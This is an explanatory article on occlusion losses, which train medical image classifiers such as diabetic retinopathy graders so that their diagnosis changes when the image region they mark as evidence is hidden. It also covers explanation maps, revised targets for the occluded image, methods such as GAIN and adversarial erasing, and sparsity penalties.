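# Occlusion losses: training a diagnostic model to change its answer when the evidence it cites is hidden

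## How a diagnostic model marks its evidence, and how hiding pixels tests it

An occlusion loss is a penalty used to train an image classifier, usually one that diagnoses disease from medical images. The classifier gives a diagnosis and marks the part of the image that supports it. During training, the software blanks out the marked part, runs the classifier on what remains, and penalises the classifier if it still reports the disease. A model that bases its diagnosis on a lesion should change its answer when the lesion is hidden. The method adapts an older test for finished models, and many of its difficulties come from using that test in training.

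### Grading an eye from a photograph

The running example here is diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. Screening programmes take colour photographs of the back of the eye, and a trained reader grades them. *ExplAIn* (Quellec, Al Hajj and colleagues, 2020) cites forecasts of about 600 million people with diabetes by 2040, a third of them with retinopathy. Guidelines recommend a yearly check for every diabetic patient. This would produce far more photographs than ophthalmologists can read, so many groups have built software to grade them.

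Readers commonly use the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale, which 31 specialists from 16 countries published in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). A research scale already existed, but according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), it had too many levels for everyday practice and required doctors to compare eyes with standard photographs.

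The new scale has five grades, and each depends on visible lesions. The earliest lesion is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a capillary wall. Eyes with more advanced disease show small haemorrhages within the retina, hard exudates (deposits left by leaking vessels) and cotton wool spots (pale, fluffy patches, also called soft exudates). Later still, the veins may swell and narrow like a string of beads (venous beading), and abnormal small vessels may appear within the retina (intraretinal microvascular abnormalities, or IRMA). In the last stage, fragile new vessels grow. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) gives the quadrant counts for venous beading and IRMA as minimums, as does the table below.

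| Grade | What the reader finds | At least mild | At least moderate | At least severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities | no | no | no | no |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | yes | no | no | no |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than severe | yes | yes | no | no |
| Severe | Any one of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; definite venous beading in two or more quadrants; prominent IRMA in one or more. No proliferative signs | yes | yes | yes | no |
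| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the vitreous gel or in front of the retina | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The four columns on the right turn one choice among five grades into four yes/no labels, which is how Quellec and colleagues set up the task. The labels are cumulative, so an eye with moderate retinopathy gets two yeses and two noes. An eye with no retinopathy gets four noes, and an image to which experts assigned no disease label is called a background image. If somebody hides every lesion in a photograph, the right output for the altered picture is also four noes, the same as for a background image.

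The classifier is typically a convolutional network, a stack of layers that pass small learned filters over the image. It takes in the pixels and outputs four probabilities, one per label. Training compares each probability $p$ with the expert's label using a loss called cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when the label is yes and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is no. When the label is yes, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Training then adjusts the filters slightly to lower the total loss.

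The total loss has no term for location. The experts supplied image-level labels, which record that the eye has moderate retinopathy but not where the lesions are. So if something else in the training photographs happens to correlate with disease, the network can use that instead and reach an equally low loss.

### Maps of the evidence

An explanation map scores each pixel or patch of an image by how strongly the model marks it as evidence for a diagnosis. These maps are also called saliency maps, heatmaps or attribution maps. Some models, such as ExplAIn, produce a map as part of their output. More often, engineers compute the map afterwards from a network trained only for diagnosis.

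Class activation mapping, or CAM, does this for networks of one particular build. The last filter layer of such a network puts out a stack of small grids, one per learned feature, and each cell holds how strongly that feature responds at that place. The network averages each grid to a single number and takes a weighted sum of those averages as its score for a label. CAM applies the same weights before the averaging:

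$$M_n(x,y)=\sum_l w_{l,n}\,T_{l}(x,y)$$

Here $T_l$ is the $l$-th grid and $w_{l,n}$ is its weight for label $n$. Averaging $M_n$ over all cells gives the score, up to a constant, so the map shows how much each cell contributes to the score.

Grad-CAM does not need the network architecture that CAM requires. For each cell of a grid, it computes the gradient, which is how much the score for a label would rise if the activity in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over the cells to get the grid's weight. It then computes the weighted sum of the grids, as CAM does, and keeps only the positive values.

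Both maps are coarse. A network that shrinks a 448-pixel-wide photograph 32-fold leaves a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and a microaneurysm fills only a small part of one cell. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that fine structures such as capillary haemorrhages can decide the classification of a medical image. They also point to a worse problem, that neither method guarantees its map reflects how the model reached its output. A cell deep in the network takes in information from a wide area of the photograph, so a cell over a lesion may be bright because of something other than the lesion.

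### The occlusion test

A more direct approach is to change the image and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network trained on everyday photographs located the object in a picture or got by on the surroundings. Their occlusion test needs only a finished model and an image:

1. Run the model on the untouched image and note the probability of the correct label.
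2. Cover one corner of the image with a grey square, run the model again and note the new probability.
3. Move the square along and repeat until it has visited the whole image.
4. At each position, record the probability. The places where it fell furthest are the places the output depended on most.

In an invented example, a photograph of an eye shows one microaneurysm near the centre, and the model gives "at least mild" a probability of 0.90. The tester divides the photograph into nine patches. Each cell below shows the probability with that patch covered, followed by the drop from 0.90.

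| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.00) |
| Centre | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.90 (0.00) |
| Bottom | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.92 (−0.02) |

The drops make up the explanation map. The centre patch carries nearly all the evidence. Covering the bottom right patch made the model slightly more confident, so its drop is negative, and whatever it contains counted a little against the diagnosis.

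Zeiler and Fergus showed three photographs treated this way. In one, when the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the model's top answer became "tennis ball" if a nearby ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top filter layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct label fell most when the square covered a wheel. Three pictures are weak evidence for their general claim that the model localises objects. But the car picture shows that the most active feature in a layer can respond to a different part of the image from the one the output depends on, which is a reason to distrust a map built from activity alone.

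Occlusion takes a lot of computing time because the model must run again for each position of the square. A 448 by 448 photograph needs about 2,000 runs with 10-pixel patches set side by side, and about 200,000 with one pixel covered at a time. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, say the pixel-by-pixel version can take up to several hours per image. They still treat occlusion as the benchmark for other mapping methods because it links a change in the input directly to a change in the output.

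Sliding a single square across the image can miss evidence that appears in more than one place, as it can in retinopathy. Suppose a second eye has two microaneurysms far apart, and the model gives it a probability of 0.94. Covering either lesion lowers the probability only to 0.90, because the other is still visible. Covering both would lower it to 0.08, but the square never covers both at once. The resulting map is almost blank, even though the two lesions together are practically all the evidence there is.

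### Two ways for a map to be right

People who praise an explanation map may mean its localisation or its faithfulness. Localisation is how well the map overlaps the lesions that experts outlined, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) strictly defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

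An invented case pulls the two apart. A hospital photographs its advanced patients with one camera and its routine patients with another, and the first camera has a speck of dust on the lens that leaves a faint smudge at the edge of each picture. A classifier trained on these photographs learns the smudge. Its explanation map, however, comes from a method that tends to light up small, high-contrast structures, and so the map sits neatly on the haemorrhages. An ophthalmologist compares map and photograph and is satisfied. Then somebody runs the occlusion test:

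| What the tester covers | Probability of "at least moderate" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 |
| The haemorrhages | 0.91 |
| The smudge | 0.15 |

The map's localisation is excellent, but its faithfulness is close to zero. A map that marked the smudge would have had poor localisation and high faithfulness, and it would have been more useful because the hospital would have learned from it to stop using the classifier.

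Poolpol and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in breast MRI. They trained a three-way classifier (no lesion, benign, malignant) and computed maps for it by seven methods. In the malignant case they displayed, all the maps tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion. The methods still scored quite differently on deletion and insertion curves, which track the model's output as patches are removed or restored in the order the map ranks them. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking of methods might not hold for a better one. A map can still be faithful to a poor classifier, though, because a faithful map shows what the model depends on, whether or not its diagnoses are correct.

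Singh and colleagues argue that similarity to what a human expert expects is the more practically relevant of the two properties, and they want experts' ratings of maps to be a critical part of developing such systems. They concede that raters may favour a map that meets their expectations over one that explains the model's behaviour. Expert agreement may well be enough for a doctor who wants help finding lesions, but it can't show whether the model used those lesions, which is what the hospital with the dusty lens needed to know.

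### Necessary and sufficient regions

Even "what the output depends on" is ambiguous, as the eye with two microaneurysms suggests. It can mean a necessary region, whose removal changes the diagnosis, or a sufficient region, which yields the same diagnosis when everything else is removed. Wagner and colleagues' method uses both ideas, looking for either the smallest region whose deletion changes the output or the smallest region that preserves the output when kept alone.

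Under the ICDR scale, necessary and sufficient regions can differ greatly in size. Suppose a model applies the scale perfectly to an eye with exactly 21 haemorrhages in each quadrant, 84 in all, and no other lesions. It grades the eye severe because every quadrant has more than 20. Hiding any one haemorrhage leaves 20 in its quadrant, so the grade drops to moderate. For the label "at least severe", any one haemorrhage is therefore a necessary region, while a sufficient region must contain all 84. For "at least mild", any one haemorrhage is sufficient, and the smallest necessary region contains all 84, because the answer stays yes as long as any of them remains.

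So a map can be correct on one reading and badly wrong on the other, and the right reading depends on the label. In the photographs that Wagner and colleagues tried, deleting usually took fewer pixels than preserving, as with the "at least severe" label. The pattern is reversed when a model has to reach "no" on all four labels, and every lesion must be hidden.

### From a test to a training target

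Zeiler and Fergus fixed both halves of their experiment in advance. The network had finished training, and the square went everywhere regardless of what the picture contained. Wagner and colleagues kept the network fixed but let the hidden region vary. They describe the altered image as

$$e = m\cdot x + (1-m)\cdot r$$

where $x$ is the original image, $r$ is a reference image with little information in it (they use plain grey), and $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1: at 1 the original pixel stays and at 0 the reference replaces it. An optimiser then adjusts the mask, image by image, until it has found a small region whose removal lowers the score. The mask changes and the model stays as it was, so the result still describes a model that nobody adjusted to do well on the test.

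An occlusion loss uses the hiding of pixels to train the model itself. The network produces a map of its evidence, the software hides what the map marks, and the network's output on the altered image becomes part of the training loss. Quellec and colleagues use one altered copy of each image instead of the thousands that a sliding square requires, so the process is fast enough to repeat throughout training. Each update pushes the network towards a low disease score on images with the marked region hidden.

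Training with an occlusion loss changes what a low score shows, because the model has now been optimised to produce a large drop. In the original test, the model had never been trained on images with grey squares. After occlusion training, the drop can arise in more than one way. The map may have moved onto the lesions that the diagnosis depends on, or the network may have learned to answer "no" whenever part of the image is blank.

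## The occlusion loss and the revised target

Each training step with an occlusion loss runs the network twice:

1. The network takes in the image $x$ and outputs its probabilities, $f(x)$, and an explanation map, $m(x)$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. The software multiplies each pixel by one minus its map value. This gives the occluded image $x' = x\,(1-m(x))$, in which pixels marked 1 have vanished and pixels marked 0 stay as they were.
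3. The network (or, in some systems, a second network) takes in $x'$ and outputs $f(x')$.
4. The software compares $f(x)$ with the experts' labels $y$. It compares $f(x')$ with the revised target $y'$, the answer that counts as correct once the evidence is gone. It adds the two losses and adjusts the network's weights to lower the total.

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(f(x'),\,y'\big)$$

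Here $\ell$ is any measure of error, such as cross-entropy, and $\beta$ sets how much the second error counts. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. An entry of 1 in the mask $m$ hides a pixel, whereas in Wagner and colleagues' formula it keeps the pixel.

Multiplying by $1-m$ pulls the marked pixels towards zero. If pixel values start at 0, zero is black. That is awkward for retinal images, because a haemorrhage is already a dark spot and blacking it out may leave something that looks like a bigger haemorrhage. Engineers usually subtract the average colour from their images before training, so zero is then the average colour.

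### Why the mask has to be soft

Training works by gradients. The penalty on $f(x')$ can only move the map if a small change in the map makes a small change in the penalty. For pixel $j$, the formula for $x'$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_j} = -\,x_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_j}$$

If fading pixel $j$ a little further would lower the penalty, this quantity is negative, and training raises $m_j$. So when a lesion remains visible and keeps the disease score high, training tends to raise the map's values over the lesion.

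Now suppose the software uses a hard cut-off and hides every pixel whose map value exceeds 0.5. A pixel that goes from 0.45 to 0.46 stays fully visible, and one that goes from 0.80 to 0.81 stays fully hidden. The penalty does not change in either case, so its gradient with respect to the map is zero. The network can still learn to output $y'$ for the occluded picture, but the penalty does not move the map towards the right place.

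The usual remedy is to replace the hard step with a steep S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega (A-\psi)}}$$

Here $A$ is the raw map value, $\psi$ the threshold and $\omega$ the steepness. With $\psi = 0.5$ and $\omega = 10$, raw values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.98. Raising $\omega$ to 100 makes the mask almost as crisp as a hard cut-off, but it also brings back the hard cut-off's gradient problem. At a raw value of 0.6, the slope of the curve falls from about 2 to less than 0.005, and the gradient shrinks with it. *Find it if You Can* (Stammes, Runia and colleagues, 2020) uses this curve so that gradients from later computations can flow back into the network that makes the map.

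A threshold is optional. Kweon, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Unlocking the Potential of Ordinary Classifier*, divide the map by its largest value and use the result directly as the mask. This is also differentiable, but a pixel with a value of 0.4 keeps 60% of its intensity, and a half-faded lesion may still be recognisable. Soft weightings generally have this trade-off. Hassanin, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Methods in Deep Learning*, a survey of techniques that weight parts of an image, note that soft weightings can be trained by gradients but also give some weight to things outside the region of interest.

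### Which answer is right for the altered image

The experts labelled only the original photograph, so the system's designer needs a rule for producing the target $y'$ for the occluded one. In an invented example, an eye has microaneurysms and one haemorrhage, so its grade is moderate and its four cumulative labels are (1, 1, 0, 0). If the software hides the haemorrhage, only microaneurysms remain visible, and an ophthalmologist would grade the eye mild, or (1, 0, 0, 0).

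The table gives the loss for three possible outputs under four rules. The loss is the mean squared error (the average squared difference between output and target), except in the second column of losses, where it is only the squared score for "at least moderate".

| Output on the occluded image | No disease: (0, 0, 0, 0) | "At least moderate" driven down, other labels free | Only the lost label removed: (1, 0, 0, 0) | Original labels kept: (1, 1, 0, 0) |
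|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0) | 0.3275 | 0.49 | 0.1275 | 0.0275 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.205 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.205 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.205 | 0.405 |

The middle output matches the ophthalmologist. Its loss is 0.005 when the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), compared with 0.1275 for an output that still reports moderate disease. Under the no-disease target, the same correct output has a loss of 0.205, and the only legitimate way for the network to lower it is to extend the map to the microaneurysms. The no-disease target therefore suits a map meant to mark all the disease in the eye, but not one meant to mark the evidence for a single grade. A loss that only drives down one score does not favor either the middle or the bottom output, so the map for "at least moderate" can spread over the microaneurysms without increasing the loss.

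The retinal case is an illustration, but Kweon and colleagues built a system for everyday photographs that revises labels in this partial way. For each photograph, their software picks one of the labelled classes at random, hides the region marked for it, and removes that class from the labels to form the revised target. Their example is a picture of a dog and a sofa. If the map for "sofa" misses part of the sofa, the classifier still gives "sofa" a score of 0.43 on the occluded picture, and the penalty pushes the map to grow. If the map spreads onto the dog, the score for "dog" falls while the target still includes a dog, and the penalty pushes the map back off the dog.

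They tested this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which annotators had outlined 20 classes of object by hand. They scored the maps by mean overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. Maps from an ordinary classifier scored 47.8%. When the software hid all the marked objects at once and emptied the label, the maps scored 53.3%, and with the partial target they scored 56.0%. That 2.7-point gain is fair-sized, given that the two targets differ only in photographs with more than one class, about 40% of the training set. The gain depended on using a separate classifier, already trained and then held fixed, to score the occluded pictures. When the network in training scored its own occluded pictures, the partial target gave 47.1%, slightly worse than no occlusion training at all.

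Subtracting a label works for dogs and sofas because each label has its own object, but retinopathy grades overlap. If the software hides the microaneurysms in the invented eye and leaves the haemorrhage, the eye is still moderate and the right target is still (1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting "at least mild" would give (0, 1, 0, 0), which would mean that the eye has moderate disease but not even mild disease. If the eye had two haemorrhages and the map covered one, no label should change. Writing the correct partial target requires knowing which lesions remain visible, and image-level labels do not record that. This information isn't needed when every lesion is hidden, which makes the all-zero target used by Quellec and colleagues in ExplAIn practical.

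### When there is no healthy class

All-zero targets require a classifier that can output "none of these", which many can't. If every training image belongs to exactly one class, the network usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A network that sorts tissue samples into benign and malignant tumours must therefore split all the probability between those two classes, whatever the image shows.

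If the software hides the malignant cells in a malignant sample, "benign" is a poor revised target, because a benign tumour has its own appearance and a blank patch does not show it. The same rule would make even less sense for a benign sample, because hiding the benign cells would change the right answer to "malignant".

One solution is a uniform target, which represents ignorance. *Min-max Entropy for Weakly Supervised Pointwise Localization* (2019) splits each image into a region that supports the label and a remainder that does not. The network has to predict the label from the first region, and on the remainder the target is $1/c$ for each of the $c$ classes. With two classes, an output of (0.5, 0.5) matches this target and has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while a confident (0.9, 0.1) has 1.20. *Deep Interpretable Classification and Weakly-Supervised Segmentation of Histology Images via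 Max-Min Uncertainty* (2020) applies the same idea to microscope images of tissue. Its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which here is the cross-entropy minus its minimum of 0.69. The penalty is therefore 0 for an ideal output, and the gradients are the same.

An even split is a convention, however. If 80% of the samples in a hospital are malignant, a well-calibrated model that sees no evidence should answer 0.8, the chance of malignancy before anyone examines the sample. A target of 0.5 trains it to underestimate that chance. The all-zero target for retinal photographs has a firmer basis, because a photograph with no visible lesions is graded "no apparent retinopathy".

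### GAIN, an early general version

The Guided Attention Inference Network, or GAIN, made an explanation map part of training two years before ExplAIn. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, designed it to solve a problem in segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Outlining by hand is slow, so researchers often start from the explanation maps of a classifier trained only on image-level labels. Such a classifier needs only enough evidence to name the object, so its map for a bird may cover just the head, which makes it a poor starting point for an outline.

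GAIN runs two streams through one set of weights. The first is an ordinary classifier. For each class $c$ in the image's label, the software computes a Grad-CAM map $A^c$ during the training step itself. The gradient calculation that Grad-CAM needs does not update the network. With the network that Li and colleagues used, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. A sigmoid threshold $T$, of the kind described above, turns it into a soft mask, and the software removes the masked region:

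$$I^{*c} = I - T(A^c)\odot I$$

$I$ is the image and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so this is $x(1-m)$ in other symbols. The second stream takes in $I^{*c}$ and outputs a score $s^c$ for the class whose evidence has gone. The average of these scores over the $n$ classes in the label is the attention mining loss:

$$L_{am} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s^c(I^{*c}), \qquad L_{self} = L_{cl} + \alpha L_{am}$$

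$L_{cl}$ is the classification loss, and $\alpha$, which has the same role as $\beta$, was 1 in all the GAIN experiments. GAIN has no full revised target, because it pushes down only one score for each occluded copy and leaves the others free. If the map marks only the bird's head, the body remains in $I^{*c}$, the score for "bird" stays high, and the penalty pushes the map to include the body too.

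Li and colleagues measured the effect on PASCAL VOC 2012 with about 10,600 training photographs. They used every pixel that scored above 20% of a map's maximum as a seed for SEC, an existing segmentation method that grows seeds into outlines. With GAIN's maps, SEC reached a mean overlap of 55.3% on the validation images and 56.8% on the test images, compared with 50.7% and 51.7% for SEC on its own. Without a final step that tidies the edges, the gap on the validation images grew from 4.6 points to 6.0, so the improvement does not come from the tidying.

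Kweon and colleagues later got a much smaller gain from the method. When they re-ran it with a newer network, GAIN's maps scored 48.3%, against 47.8% for an ordinary classifier, and after edge-tidying both scored 53.7%. Their test differed somewhat from the original. They scored the maps directly on the training images and hid all the labelled classes at once, whereas Li and colleagues' equations hide one at a time. Still, the result suggests that the size of the original gain depended a good deal on the rest of the system.

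All of these numbers measure localisation. A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing what the classifier relies on. Boats in PASCAL VOC usually sit on water, so an ordinary classifier can learn to recognise the water. The team collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and tested whether each model predicted a boat in each picture.

| Training | Boats without water | Water without boats | Overall accuracy |
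|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| GAIN, image-level labels only | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| GAIN with 78 hand-outlined boats | 84% | 84% | 84% |

GAIN roughly halved the false alarms on empty water but barely helped with boats on land. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to treat the boat and the surrounding water together as the evidence. That fits the attention mining loss, which penalises the map for missing evidence but not for including water. The network needed some human-drawn outlines to learn to exclude the water. In the last row, an extra term penalises the squared difference between the map and the outline of the boat.

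The test set has only 100 pictures, so small differences in the table mean little. The six-point gain on boats without water, for example, is a difference of three pictures. The jump from 30% to 62% is too large to dismiss as chance.

### Keeping the original label

Some training schemes hide the evidence but keep the original label. The last column of the table for the invented eye shows this case. The loss there is lowest when the model still predicts moderate disease after the haemorrhage is hidden.

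Morales, Talavera and Remeseiro (2020), in *Playing to distraction*, deliberately hide the evidence a classifier relies on most, so that it learns to use as many features as possible. Their classifiers distinguish 196 models of car or 100 variants of aircraft. With a probability of 0.25 for each training batch, the software computes a Grad-CAM map for every image, blacks out the pixels that score above 0.85 and trains on the result with the original label. The hard cut-off does no harm because the method needs no gradient through the map.

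With a standard network, the method raised accuracy modestly, from 84.9% to 87.1% on cars and from 73.1% to 74.9% on aircraft, averaged over five runs. In the example maps, the ordinary classifier's evidence was confined to one small area, while the new classifier's covered nearly the whole vehicle. On a third data set, of food-related scenes from wearable cameras, accuracy was 68% with the method and 67% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

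When part of an image is hidden, the right target depends on whether the image still shows what the label names. A car with its radiator grille hidden is still the same model, so keeping the original label usefully trains the network to look at the wheels and lights too. An eye with its only microaneurysm hidden no longer shows any retinopathy. If the label is still "mild", the network can lower its loss only by using something else in the photograph that goes with mild disease, which in the hospital with the dusty lens would be the smudge. Hiding the same pixels therefore trains the network to use other evidence if the label is kept, and to rely on the hidden evidence if the label is changed.

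Segmentation researchers found early that keeping the same label stops working once too much of the object is hidden. *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (2017) hides the most distinctive part of an object, trains a classifier on what remains with the same label, and repeats the process to find a new part each time. The first rounds found useful regions. In one picture, hiding one object led the classifier to two more of the same kind. But with further rounds, the training loss settled at about 0.15, compared with 0.05 on the original images, because little of the object was left to recognise. A fourth round lowered the segmentation score by 2.1% because the maps had begun to include background.

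Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention*, explain the drift with the example of a train on rails. When the train is hidden but the label is still "train", the rails are the best evidence left. Their network combines two targets. One branch hides the strongest evidence and keeps the label, so that the map grows. Another receives only the area that the map scored lowest, with a target of all zeros, so that the network learns to find no object in the background. On PASCAL VOC 2012, this gave a mean overlap of 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for an earlier label-keeping method that they rebuilt for comparison.

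Stammes and colleagues divide the two lessons between two networks. A localiser produces the map, and an adversary tries to recognise the object once the marked region is hidden. The adversary trains with the original label, so it learns to use the remaining evidence. The localiser trains to lower the adversary's score for the hidden class, which it can do only by marking that evidence as well. They report a gain of 2.1 points of overlap over their baseline. The adversary is a harder test for the localiser than an ordinary classifier, but it can also learn to recognise the rails.

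*Iterative Attention Mining for Weakly Supervised Thoracic Disease Pattern Localization* (2018) applies label-keeping to chest X-rays, hiding evidence in the network's internal grids for one disease at a time. The paper warns that after erasure the network may overfit to spurious regions and classify an X-ray by remembering part of that image. A segmentation method can tolerate some of this drift if its maps improve on balance, but the drift is more worrying in a diagnostic system because it is the fault that an occlusion loss is meant to remove.

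### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work still trains with maps but often changes what the penalty acts on. *P-TAME* (2025) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a separate component to produce maps for it. It masks the image with the map, runs the classifier again and penalises the map if the classifier no longer gives its original answer. The target is therefore the classifier's prediction, right or wrong. The map learns to mark a region sufficient for that prediction, whereas GAIN's map learns to leave no evidence outside the marked region. Because the classifier is fixed, it can't adapt to masked images, which avoids one complication of the occlusion loss, but P-TAME also can't correct a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence.

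Other papers still use occlusion in its older role, to check maps after they are computed. *Region-CAM* (2025) introduces a new way to compute maps and reports that hiding the regions they mark lowers the classifier's scores more than hiding those marked by Grad-CAM and two related methods.

Three papers from 2026 train the classifier and apply the penalty directly to the map, so they hide nothing and need no revised target. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) adds a term computed from the Grad-CAM map, weighted by $\alpha$, to the cross-entropy loss, and compares several scores from which the map can be computed. *Learning To Focus* (2026) uses a general-purpose segmentation model to outline anatomy in response to prompts such as "lungs". Its penalty compares the total strength of the map inside and outside that outline and corrects the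 network when the outside dominates. The penalty does not force all the evidence inside, so it tolerates rough outlines.

*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) uses boxes that experts drew around each abnormality. For each disease present in an image, the penalty is the share of the map's retained evidence that falls outside the boxes for that disease. The evidence does not have to fill a box, since a box around an irregular lesion also contains healthy tissue. Using separate boxes for each disease solves the problem of overlapping diseases that complicates $y'$, but only for images in which an expert has drawn the boxes.

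These penalties would have helped with the boats, where a few outlines worked and the attention mining loss did not. But they only constrain where the map lies. They don't depend on whether the output changes when the marked region is hidden, so the classifier from the hospital with the dusty lens could satisfy them.

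## Why the loss needs a sparsity penalty

A network can satisfy the occlusion loss without finding any lesions. If the map gives every pixel a value of 1, the occluded image is blank, and the network only has to learn to answer "no disease" for a blank image. The occlusion loss then falls to zero for every photograph, even though the map does not show where the disease is.

Designers therefore add a sparsity penalty, a term that grows with the area or total strength of the map. A map that marks nothing minimizes this penalty, but it also leaves the original photograph unchanged, with the lesions still visible. A useful map falls between marking nothing and marking the whole image, and the weight of the penalty relative to the occlusion loss determines how much the trained model marks.

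Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, got the first empty solution, marking everything, when they removed the penalty in tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They train a mask generator and a classifier together. Noise replaces everything outside the marked region, and the classifier has to name the right class from what remains, so the generator learns to mark a sufficient region. But marking everything is as easy a way to lower this loss as it is to lower an occlusion loss, because the classifier still gets the whole picture.

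| Training | Accuracy on the marked region | Area under the insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| With the sparsity penalty | 67.2% | 61.1% |
| Without it | 74.9% | 27.4% |

Without the penalty, the maps came out almost uniformly white. This nearly guaranteed the low insertion score, because a uniform map gives no order in which to restore the pixels. But accuracy rose by nearly eight points, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have dropped the penalty.

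### What a marked pixel costs

The usual sparsity penalty is the L1 norm of the map, which is the sum of its absolute values. Map values lie between 0 and 1, so dividing the sum by the number of pixels $Z$ gives the mean map value. Quellec and colleagues use this form. The total loss becomes

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j m_j$$

For a map of zeros and ones, the last term is $\gamma$ times the fraction of the image marked. If the rest of the map and the network stay fixed, a region $R$ that covers a fraction $a$ of the image is worth marking only if

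$$\beta\,\big[\ell_{R\ \text{visible}} - \ell_{R\ \text{hidden}}\big] > \gamma\,a$$

Suppose the occlusion loss is the squared disease score, its weight $\beta$ is 0.1, and the sparsity penalty's weight $\gamma$ is 0.5. An eye has one lesion that covers 1% of the image, and the score is 0.9 with the lesion visible and 0 with it hidden. Hiding the lesion reduces the weighted occlusion loss by 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 and adds a penalty of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the lesion stays marked. Hiding a patch of healthy tissue of the same size adds the same penalty but doesn't reduce the occlusion loss, so training removes the patch from the map.

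The rule does not depend on whether a region is a lesion. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, marking 1% of the image adds only 0.001 to the loss, and a patch that lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.49 just about offsets that penalty. A low weight therefore lets the model mark a good deal of tissue that hardly affects the output.

The L1 penalty is also the same whether the mask covers 1% of the image at full strength or 2% at half strength. Formby and colleagues object that a network can often reduce the penalty by dimming the whole mask instead of selecting anything. A milder version of this occurs in the one-lesion example. If fading the lesion lowers the score proportionally, the map with the lowest total loss at $\gamma = 3$ gives the lesion a value of about 0.81, because the last faint trace of the lesion adds almost nothing to the squared score.

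### Two lesions and an empty map

The marginal rule works poorly when lesions are redundant. For example, an eye might have two lesions, each covering 1% of the image. The score is 0.99 with both visible, 0.9 with one visible and 0 with neither. The table gives the loss, 0.1 × score² + $\gamma$ × area, for three values of $\gamma$.

| Lesions hidden | Score | Occlusion term | Area term | Total at $\gamma=1$ | Total at $\gamma=3$ | Total at $\gamma=6$ |
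|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.081 | 0.01$\gamma$ | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.02$\gamma$ | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.120 |

Hiding both lesions lowers the unpenalized loss by 0.098 and adds a penalty of 0.02$\gamma$, so it reduces the total loss if $\gamma$ is below about 4.9. Hiding only the first lowers the unpenalized loss by 0.017 and adds a penalty of 0.01$\gamma$, so it reduces the total only if $\gamma$ is below about 1.7. Between these values, a search that adds one lesion at a time stops at an empty map, even though marking both would give a lower total. At $\gamma=3$, marking the first lesion raises the total from 0.098 to 0.111, and marking the second as well lowers it to 0.060.

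Gradient training can fade both lesions at once, but this helps little here. Suppose the model detects each visible lesion with an independent probability of 0.9, which reproduces the scores in the table, and that this probability falls in proportion as the lesion fades. Starting from an empty map, fading both lesions slightly lowers the loss only if $\gamma$ is below about 1.8. The model is nearly certain at first, so slight fading barely changes its score.

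The result also depends on the map's starting point. If both lesions are already hidden at $\gamma=3$, uncovering one raises the loss from 0.060 to 0.111, so a map that starts out covering both will tend to keep covering them. Starting training with a low weight and raising it gradually would probably help.

Quellec and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1, which is low enough to avoid the trap in this example. Their system has another safeguard, because it computes the diagnosis from the map. They point out that if its maps had no marked pixels, the system would diagnose every eye as healthy, and the ordinary classification loss would penalize that. A classifier that diagnoses from the whole photograph and produces its map separately lacks this safeguard.

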